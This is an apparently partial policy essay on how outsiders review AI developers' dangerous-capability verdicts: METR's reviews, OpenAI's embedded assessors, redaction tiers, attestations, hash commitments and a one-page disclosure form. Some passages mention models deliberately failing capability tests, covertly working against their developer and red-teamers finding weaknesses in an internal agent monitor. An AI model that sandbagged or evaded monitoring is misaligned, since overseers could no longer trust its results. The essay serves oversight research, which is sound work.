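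Anthropic's policy also lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of the company's directors, request an external review of a risk report. Both thezvi and The Next Web noted that the trust had not requested one by the time the August report came out, and thezvi urged it to do so next time. The power is useful because management doesn't have to volunteer for a review, but it has no effect unless the trust uses it. METR has since reviewed two sections of that report, publishing its review of the misalignment section in October and its review of the automated research section in November.

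### Building an independent assessment

A reviewer who checks a developer's argument can reject a step in it or ask for more evidence, but the developer has already chosen the questions. METR tried to go further in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR wrote the assessment itself and stated that, except where the report said otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Readers cannot see the redacted material, but they at least have an outsider's word that it would not have changed the result.

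On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, unreleased models and conversations with staff. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* explains that their tasks and terms differ considerably.

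| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access; a broader study of monitoring is still under discussion |
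| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

None of the four will check whether a model has reached a threshold in biology or hacking. Their work is still relevant to such verdicts, which assume that the model did not deliberately fail its capability tests. A model that can covertly work against its developer could also do that. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's training encouraged covert subversion, whether strong testing brings it out, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether it would show up in their reasoning. Transluce may address the verdicts more directly in a follow-up planned for early 2027, which would include information on how test results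 affect release decisions.

Critics compared the programme with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help a reviewer find its blind spots. Mother Jones added that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to.

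OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These statements are consistent with access that falls well short of an employee's, and the critics' main factual points about Slack and approved contacts appear to stand.

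METR had asked for more access. In October it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", according to Mother Jones. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

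Apollo's published terms show how the rules on staff could work in practice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The terms are stricter about what employees tell Apollo, which it cannot publish unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

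Suppose Dunmore agrees to the same terms, and an engineer tells the assessor that Dunmore tested five versions of D4 and published the lowest score. The assessor can print this if it finds the other four scores in the test records. If it can't see those records, it has to ask Dunmore to confirm the engineer's account. If Dunmore refuses, readers will learn that it refused to confirm something, but not what it was. That is better than telling them nothing, but it makes access to records much more important. Slack messages are one place an assessor might find independent evidence.

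The rule also has a legitimate purpose, which is to let a company correct errors before an assessor publishes them, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said publicly that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Thezvi reports that they had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI had ostensibly fired them for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were fair, they give other employees a reason to say less to assessors. Thezvi still welcomed the programme because the assessors are credible and OpenAI hired them voluntarily, but he did not think it fulfilled Altman's promise.

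### What a reviewer should disclose about itself

Readers also need information about the reviewers. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a standard set of details that should accompany any evaluation of an AI system. These include who the reviewers are, what expertise they have, and what they evaluated and how. They also include what access, money and time the reviewers had, who selected and paid them, and whether anyone else checked the work. The reviewers should also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

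Staufer and colleagues graded 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and outside evaluators, on these points from 0 (no information) to 2 (a comprehensive account). Reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluation covered, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity (how the reviewers were chosen and paid). No report scored 2 in either of the last two categories. All seven reports from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo and the UK institute) scored 0 on integrity, while three developers' papers scored 1.

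Like STREAM's grades, these measure only disclosure. The sample also predates METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Those reviews include much of what was missing, such as dates, documents received and the terms of publication. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for this work but that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. METR still depends on these companies, because it could not do much of its work without them.

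Other reviewers also have ties. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that SecureBio's virology test was among the three most common benchmarks in developers' biology evaluations. SecureBio therefore knows the evidence better than almost anyone, but when it reviews a biology verdict, it may have to judge how much weight to give its own test. Goodfire's tie is commercial. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Thezvi thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. Readers can allow for such ties if reviewers disclose them.

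Anthropic sets its own standard for embedded evaluators. They must be experts who understand how a test can fail, and they must not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. They must also have access that extends to training and safeguards, and be free to publish. But Anthropic also decides who meets these conditions, and experts quoted by NDTV object that Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own reviewers.

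### What access has turned up, and what it can miss

Reviewers can work inside a company and still establish little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title and raises the question of how to ensure that such access produces useful results. For example, the three researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack initially had two days at OpenAI and eventually six, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output often left out key details or was wrong and overconfident.

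Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs made a similar objection to METR's place at Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. Six people who must read internal documents and also design their own tests will leave much of the material unread. Krell still preferred the arrangement to none, and another security specialist in the same article called it the best news he had seen all week.

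Reviewers also depend on the company's honesty. METR acknowledged after its first review that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer determined to game them. A single interview with one volunteer was unlikely to expose a coordinated lie. METR also has only an agreement with the company to support its requests for documents, without the legal authority of a bank examiner.

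Most mistakes are not coordinated lies, however, and private reviewers have caught some that the public could not have seen. Anthropic believed its first answer about training pressure until METR asked how it knew. It had also counted a missing survey answer as a "no", which METR learned from private correspondence. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. That result depends much less on trust, because the testers could see for themselves whether an attack worked.

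METR judged that neither mistake at Anthropic changed the final conclusion about risk. The private review still mattered, because nobody could have known this beforehand and both mistakes concerned evidence that Anthropic had used to reassure people. The mistakes also show that a company can unintentionally misdescribe its own work, so even readers who trust its motives have reason to want its claims checked.

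Private review is slow, though. METR's first review took about ten weeks, and the one published in May 2026 took nine. By then, Anthropic had given partners access to Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the review did not cover. The researchers who used public documents to examine the Mythos 5.1 verdict needed no permission and published in the same month as the system card.

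## What to disclose so that a judgment can be checked safely

The researchers who reviewed the Mythos 5.1 verdict from public documents worked quickly, but they had to guess how many experts had taken part in Anthropic's trials. Publishing that number would not have helped anyone build a weapon. Developers withhold a good deal of similar information that would help reviewers with almost no benefit to attackers.

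### Three reasons to withhold something

A developer may keep material private because it could help an attacker, because publishing it would spoil a test, or because a competitor could use it. Each reason needs a different remedy, so a developer that labels something "sensitive" in a card should state which reason applies.

Only the first reason concerns hazard. McCaslin and colleagues give examples such as detailed information on how to acquire chemical or biological weapons or carry out critical parts of an attack, and little-known facts about specific pathogens. For D4, the hazardous material would include working protocols, the answers to the troubleshooting questions, and prompts that reliably defeat its safeguards. For a hacking test, it would include attack code for flaws that nobody has fixed.

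| Material | Main reason to withhold it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Working protocols, troubleshooting answers, live attack code | Hazard | Vetted reviewers |
| The full set of test questions | Contamination, and hazard for some questions | Vetted reviewers; one cleaned-up example for the public |
| Exact prompts and tools used in elicitation | Hazard and commercial secrecy | Vetted reviewers; hours spent and types of tool for the public |
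| Training data and model architecture | Commercial secrecy, sometimes hazard | Reviewers who need them |
| Sample sizes, survey wording, human baselines, computing budgets for tests | Rarely any | The public |
| Decision criteria, contrary evidence, dissent, the argument itself | Rarely any | The public |

Contamination occurs when test questions leak into a model's training, so that its score no longer measures its ability. A leak usually raises scores, but a developer that knows the questions could also train the model to underperform on them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives this second risk as a reason to hide a test from the developer. It describes hardware that would run a secret test on a secret model and show both sides only the result, and notes that others have built a prototype with existing secure computing.

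A developer that keeps questions secret only to protect a test can publish them when it stops using the test. Suppose 30 of Dunmore's 200 questions are hazardous and the other 170 are ordinary laboratory problems. Once models saturate the test and Dunmore retires it, Dunmore can publish the 170. Commercial secrets may take longer to lose their value, but a reviewer can usually see them under a nondisclosure agreement.

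In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, divided information from biological tests into a public tier, a tier for trusted networks such as governments and other developers, and a private tier. The public tier includes the research question, general methods, participants' expertise, main findings and limitations. The private tier covers specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets. The tier can also depend on the results. For example, if a test reveals a weakness that attackers could exploit, the Forum advises developers not to publish the weakness until they have fixed it or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed.

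Many of the Forum's experts wanted developers to publish the details of elicitation, but too few agreed to put them in the public tier. The Forum suggests publishing the number of hours spent and general principles such as the use of tools. With that information, readers could have told whether Dunmore's 36% came from an afternoon's work or a serious attempt, without getting instructions for repeating it.

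The Forum also put detailed interpretation of results in the trusted tier. This is hard to accept for a holistic determination, which rests mostly on interpretation. An interpretation can be hazardous if it identifies the exact step at which most attackers fail, but a developer can usually describe that step in general terms. Dunmore could write that every plan D4 produced contained an error a beginner would miss, without saying where the errors were.

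Some experts told the Forum that developers should be more open when they claim a model lacks an ability. A failed answer helps an attacker less than a successful one, and outsiders need details to assess the claim. The questions themselves may still be dangerous, but the argument supports publishing more about how the developer ran and judged the test.

### Limiting a claim when nobody can review its evidence

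In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed a rule for evidence that must stay private. They wrote it for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so it does not bind system card writers, but the same approach could work for system cards.

Authors would first list every safety claim in the paper. For each claim, they would state the model version and setting they tested, which tools and safeguards were active, and what remained uncertain. They would then assign the claim to a tier.

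| Tier | What the authors provide | What the claim may support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Questions, code, grading rules and enough instructions to rerun the test | A full empirical claim |
| Controlled | Private access for vetted reviewers; a public summary, reasons for the redactions and the reviewers' statement | A strong but qualified claim |
| Restricted | The claim, and an explanation of why even confidential review is impossible | Background only |

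A developer could not use restricted evidence to claim that a model is below a threshold or safe to release. Reviewers could also challenge the choice of tier, because authors might label embarrassing evidence as dangerous.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the controlled tier with an invented paper about a model tested on 2,400 private prompts. A panel finds the claim that the model is below a threshold "adequately supported within the stated scope", but adds three caveats. The grading model disagreed with the human majority on about 8% of a sample, and the authors had not allowed for this error. They had not given the model tools for longer tasks, and they had not checked whether it recognised that it was being tested.

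This statement is much more useful than a note that experts reviewed the work, but the second caveat could undermine the whole claim. Stronger elicitation alone raised D4's score from 36% to 55%. A panel could approve a rule-out whose scope excludes the conditions an attacker would use, so readers need to see the scope next to the verdict.

The rule is hardest to apply when the evidence is too dangerous to share. Suppose Dunmore asks D4 to write 50 complete protocols for growing a dangerous pathogen. Its specialists find a fatal error in each one and write notes explaining the errors. The notes are even more dangerous than the protocols, because someone could use them to correct the errors. If Dunmore cannot show this material to anyone outside, the rule allows it to report that it ran the test and that all 50 protocols failed, but not to use the test to declare D4 below the threshold.

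If that test is Dunmore's only strong evidence, the rule requires Dunmore to say it has not ruled out the ability. This seems right, because readers would otherwise have to trust Dunmore most where a mistake would do the most harm. But the rule also gives Dunmore a reason to replace a realistic test with an easier one that it can show people. The verdict could then become easier to check while resting on worse evidence.

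Dunmore could avoid this by letting one government biologist with the right clearance read some of the protocols. Even the Forum's private tier allows disclosure to government agencies where appropriate, so evidence that no outsider can review should be rare. The number of protocols read matters. If five of the 50 would work, a reader who checks ten at random has a 31% chance of missing all five, and checking 25 reduces that to about 2.5%.

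This limit makes most sense for reassuring claims, because a false alarm does far less harm than a false reassurance. Vishwarupe and colleagues also apply it to claims that a model has crossed a threshold, which would be a mistake for system cards. If D4's protocols had worked, Dunmore should say so and strengthen its safeguards, even if it could show nobody the evidence.

The rule also restricts only what a developer may claim. Dunmore could admit that it has not ruled out the ability and still release D4 with weak safeguards. The admission protects people only if Dunmore's safety policy requires it to treat a model as if it had crossed the threshold when it cannot rule out the ability, as Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 for CB-1.

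### Attestations, marked redactions and example questions

An attestation is a public statement in which an independent party confirms that it has seen withheld material and reports what it found. Under STREAM, Dunmore would leave the hazardous detail out of its card and give that detail to a body such as a government AI institute. Dunmore would say in the card that it had done so and include the body's attestation. STREAM requires the attestation to be relevant to the missing detail but does not prescribe its contents.

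A weak attestation, such as "The institute received Dunmore's elicitation methods", confirms only that Dunmore sent a file. A stronger one might read: "We read the prompts and tool settings for all 200 questions, reran 20 questions and obtained similar scores. We did not see the results for other versions of D4." Readers then know what the institute did and did not check. They still have to trust the institute, and even a strong attestation about elicitation does not show that the verdict is right.

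When developers mark a redaction, readers know that something is missing. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, would let developers redact trade secrets, material whose release would seriously compromise public safety, model security or national security, and anything the law requires them to withhold. Developers would have to note the nature of each redaction. An independent evaluator would read the full version and publish a view on whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered.

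In Dunmore's card, a useful mark might read: "About 90 words removed: the steps at which D4's plans failed. Reason: public safety. The institute has read them and agrees that they support the verdict." The mark and its stated reason come from Dunmore, so only the last sentence, which reports the institute's view, gives readers independent grounds to believe that the missing words don't contradict the verdict.

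But a developer can withhold a lot without redacting anything. METR noted that the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report contained no redactions for it to comment on. The section still relied substantially on private test suites, private monitoring and the staff survey, all of which Anthropic had only summarised. METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. So besides marking deleted words, a developer should use the card to list the documents and data behind each summary and say who has seen them.

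A cleaned-up example question shows readers the kind of task and its rough difficulty, but they cannot tell whether the other 199 questions resemble it. A developer could pick an unusually easy or unusually hard one. A hard example would make a high score look more alarming and a low score less reassuring. Dunmore could instead let an outsider choose a question at random from a numbered list, then have a biosecurity expert remove the dangerous details. If nobody could make that question safe, Dunmore could report that and let the outsider draw again.

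### Publishing a hash before the tests

Dunmore may also need to prove that it did not change its criteria after seeing D4's scores. It can do this without revealing the criteria in advance by using a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string.

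1. Before testing, Dunmore writes down which tests it will run, how it will weigh them and what results would change its verdict.
2. It adds a long random number to the document and computes the hash.
3. It publishes the hash somewhere that records the date and that Dunmore cannot edit, such as a public register.
4. It runs the tests and reaches its verdict.
5. It publishes the document and the random number, or gives them to a reviewer if the document is hazardous. Anyone who has both can compute the hash and compare it with the one in the register.

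The random number stops outsiders from guessing what the document says. Suppose the document contained only the sentence "We will not rule out the threshold if *N* of 16 staff answer yes". An outsider could compute the hash for each possible *N* and find the match in seconds. With a long random number in the file, there are far too many possibilities to try.

Cryptographers call this a commitment. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that a commitment must reveal nothing about its contents and must be impossible to open later with different contents. If Dunmore's document matches the published hash, it existed by the recorded date and has not changed since.

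The match does not prove that the document was sensible or that Dunmore followed it. *MathLedger* (2026), a technical paper on verifiable records, states that its hashes bind files together but do not check whether the contents are correct, safe or lawful. Nor does a match prove that Dunmore wrote its criteria before seeing any results. Dunmore could test D4 quietly, choose criteria that suit the results, publish the hash and then run the official test. A reviewer would need the test records to detect this.

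Dunmore could also publish hashes of five documents that set the cutoff at 35%, 40%, 45%, 50% and 60%. After D4 scores 55%, Dunmore could reveal only the 60% document and claim to have met a standard it set in advance. A register should therefore link each hash to a named model and verdict, and show which documents the developer never revealed.

A developer can also use a commitment to show that it has not swapped the model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes how a company that passes an audit could commit to the audited model and later prove to customers that it still uses the same one. But in this procedure the company sees the audit data before it commits to a model, so a dishonest company could fit its model to the data.

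This is still difficult in practice for large models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a method in which a protected area of a chip computes a hash of the model during testing and again after release. The paper describes the method as close to ready, estimates that it is one to four years away, and warns that a hash computed without protected hardware would be easier to fake. It also says that a developer's own test results provide "very little confidence" without verification.

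Even the files that report results need protection. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for testing AI agents, produces unsigned reports that anyone who handles them could edit. The protocol's developers plan to add hashes and digital signatures so that an outsider can confirm which test and which version of the agent a result belongs to. An AI developer can already use free software to publish a hash of its decision criteria, which is the most useful of these techniques for a holistic determination.

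### A one-page disclosure form

Existing reporting tools work best for scores. *Evaluation Cards* flags missing details and conflicting scores, and traces each score through five levels, from a family of related tests down to the exact scoring rule. It has one view for researchers and another for policymakers. Across about 102,000 results, *Evaluation Cards* found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result.

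Those figures come from public AI evaluations in general, few of which concern dangerous abilities. The tool also leaves commitments made before testing to separate registers, and it has no means of recording how a developer weighed a staff survey against a saturated test. A holistic determination needs its own form, which could be as short as one page:

- the claim, in one sentence;
- the threshold, with the exact wording and how the developer interpreted it;
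- each piece of evidence, whether it counts for or against the claim, and how much weight it had;
- the strongest contrary evidence, and why it did not prevail;
- the results that would have changed the verdict, and when the developer wrote them down;
- any dissent, including from people who later changed their minds;
- what the developer withheld, for which reason, and who has seen it;
- who made the decision, and on what date.

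McCaslin and colleagues provide a longer template that covers several of these points for chemical and biological tests. The one-page form covers all of them for any kind of judgment. It has a separate line for contrary evidence because a developer that lists only supporting evidence can make almost any judgment look sound.

The form might look like this for the Opus 4.6 survey. "Public" means Anthropic had published the entry in the system card or the February Risk Report. "Controlled" means METR received it privately. "Withheld" means it appeared neither in those two documents nor among the materials METR lists.

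| Line | Entry | Status before METR's review |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Opus 4.6 cannot do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | Public |
| Threshold as staff read it | Whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given "modest" improvements to tools | Controlled; the public version omitted "modest" |
| Evidence for, main weight | Survey of 16 staff. After follow-up, 15 put the chance below 50% and one had not answered directly | Public, except for the missing answer, which was controlled |
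| Evidence for, weight not stated | The model failed real tasks that an entry-level researcher would find simple | Summary public; examples of mistakes controlled |
| Evidence against | The model passed most of the automated tests' thresholds, with a 427-fold speed-up against a threshold of 100 | Public |
| What would have changed the verdict | Many yes answers from most or all parts of the company; no number set in advance | Public |
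| Dissent | Five of the 16 first answered that a replacement was likely or already possible | Public; longer summaries of the follow-up controlled; the conversations withheld |
| Respondents' experience | Some had used earlier versions; hours spent with each version unknown | First part public; hours withheld, if Anthropic recorded them |
| Decision | Made by the chief executive and the officer responsible for safety policy, before the release in early February 2026 | Public |

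None of the controlled entries about the survey looks hazardous. The word "modest", the lowest answer on the form and the missing reply would not help anyone misuse a model, and Anthropic could have published all three in February. Anthropic has a better reason to keep the conversations private, because colleagues in a group of 16 might recognise who had disagreed. The examples of mistakes might reveal details of its internal research.

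The form also makes it easy to find the weakest part of the case, which is that Anthropic did not say how many yes answers would have reversed the verdict. It could have stated that number in one sentence before the survey and published a hash of the sentence to prove when it was written.

But filling in the form would not have exposed the miscount, because in February Anthropic would probably have entered "0 of 16" in good faith. Someone outside the team would have had to compare that figure with the 16 replies and the follow-up messages, perhaps an hour's work, and attest to the result.

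The case also shows a weakness in the three tiers. METR saw the survey questions and the details of the follow-up, so the survey would belong in the controlled tier, which allows a strong but qualified claim. But METR considered the survey weak evidence. The tiers limit how strong a claim can be according to who can review the evidence, but reviewers still have to judge whether the evidence supports a claim that strong.

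### What Anthropic would require by law

Anthropic's June framework would cover developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish system cards, as well as risk reports at least every six months. Readers of a risk report should be able to follow most of the reasoning and "reach a similar overall conclusion" to someone with all the developer's information. This standard is much more demanding than what the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a member, recommended in 2025.

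Anthropic's own February report does not seem to have met this standard, since METR needed evidence from elsewhere to agree with its conclusion.

The framework requires less of system cards, where most capability judgments appear. A card would summarise the tests, the model's abilities and limitations, and how the release changes the overall risk. Developers would not have to include contrary evidence, dissent or the results that would have changed the verdict. They would also have to publish a card only when they release a model for general access, so none would have been required during the weeks when selected partners used Mythos Preview. Adding the one-page form to these requirements and applying them to partner releases would fill both gaps.

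### Objections and replies

Developers work to tight schedules, and every extra page takes time from the people who run the tests. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own sample answers and found that many of STREAM's criteria needed only a few sentences. The Opus 4.6 form consists of facts that Anthropic already had or could easily have recorded. Confidential review takes longer. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours for each paper, shared among five to seven reviewers, and propose starting with at most five papers a year. A developer that can't wait for the reviewers could publish the form at release and add the attestation later, marking it as pending until then so that readers at least know which claims no outsider has checked.

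Developers could also complete the form in bad faith, by naming an absurd condition for changing the verdict or choosing a lenient reviewer. Readers can spot an absurd condition once it is published. To deal with lenient reviewers, Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign highly rated ones to developers at random. That would help only if there were enough qualified evaluators, and Anthropic says that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist.

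A form might also make a judgment look more exact than it is. If Dunmore wrote that the red-teamers' ratings counted for 35% of its verdict, the number would mean nothing unless its managers had used it to reach that verdict. It would be more honest to use words such as "main", "supporting" and "minor", which STREAM accepts. Dunmore could also say, for each piece of evidence, whether it would have reached the same verdict without it. That is easier to work out than a percentage and more useful to a critic.

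Lawyers may object more strongly, because a developer that publishes what would have changed its verdict gives a regulator or an injured person evidence to use against it. Anthropic's proposal would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about required evaluations and disclosures, so an honest error of judgment should not by itself break that rule. But Anthropic also proposes that complying with the federal rules should not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law, and this risk will tempt developers to write vaguely. A dated record of careful reasoning may help a developer defend itself, though it will hurt one that ignored its own conditions. Making the form compulsory would at least stop developers from gaining an advantage by disclosing nothing.

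The most open developer may also attract the most criticism. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used Anthropic's published 427-fold speed-up to argue that the company's rule-out was becoming untenable. Thezvi was also harsh about the survey, but he added that "everyone else's system is worse than this one". Critics can reduce the extra criticism that openness attracts by making comparisons like his and by counting a rival's missing answers as faults. This is much easier if every developer uses the same form, because missing answers are then as visible as bad ones.
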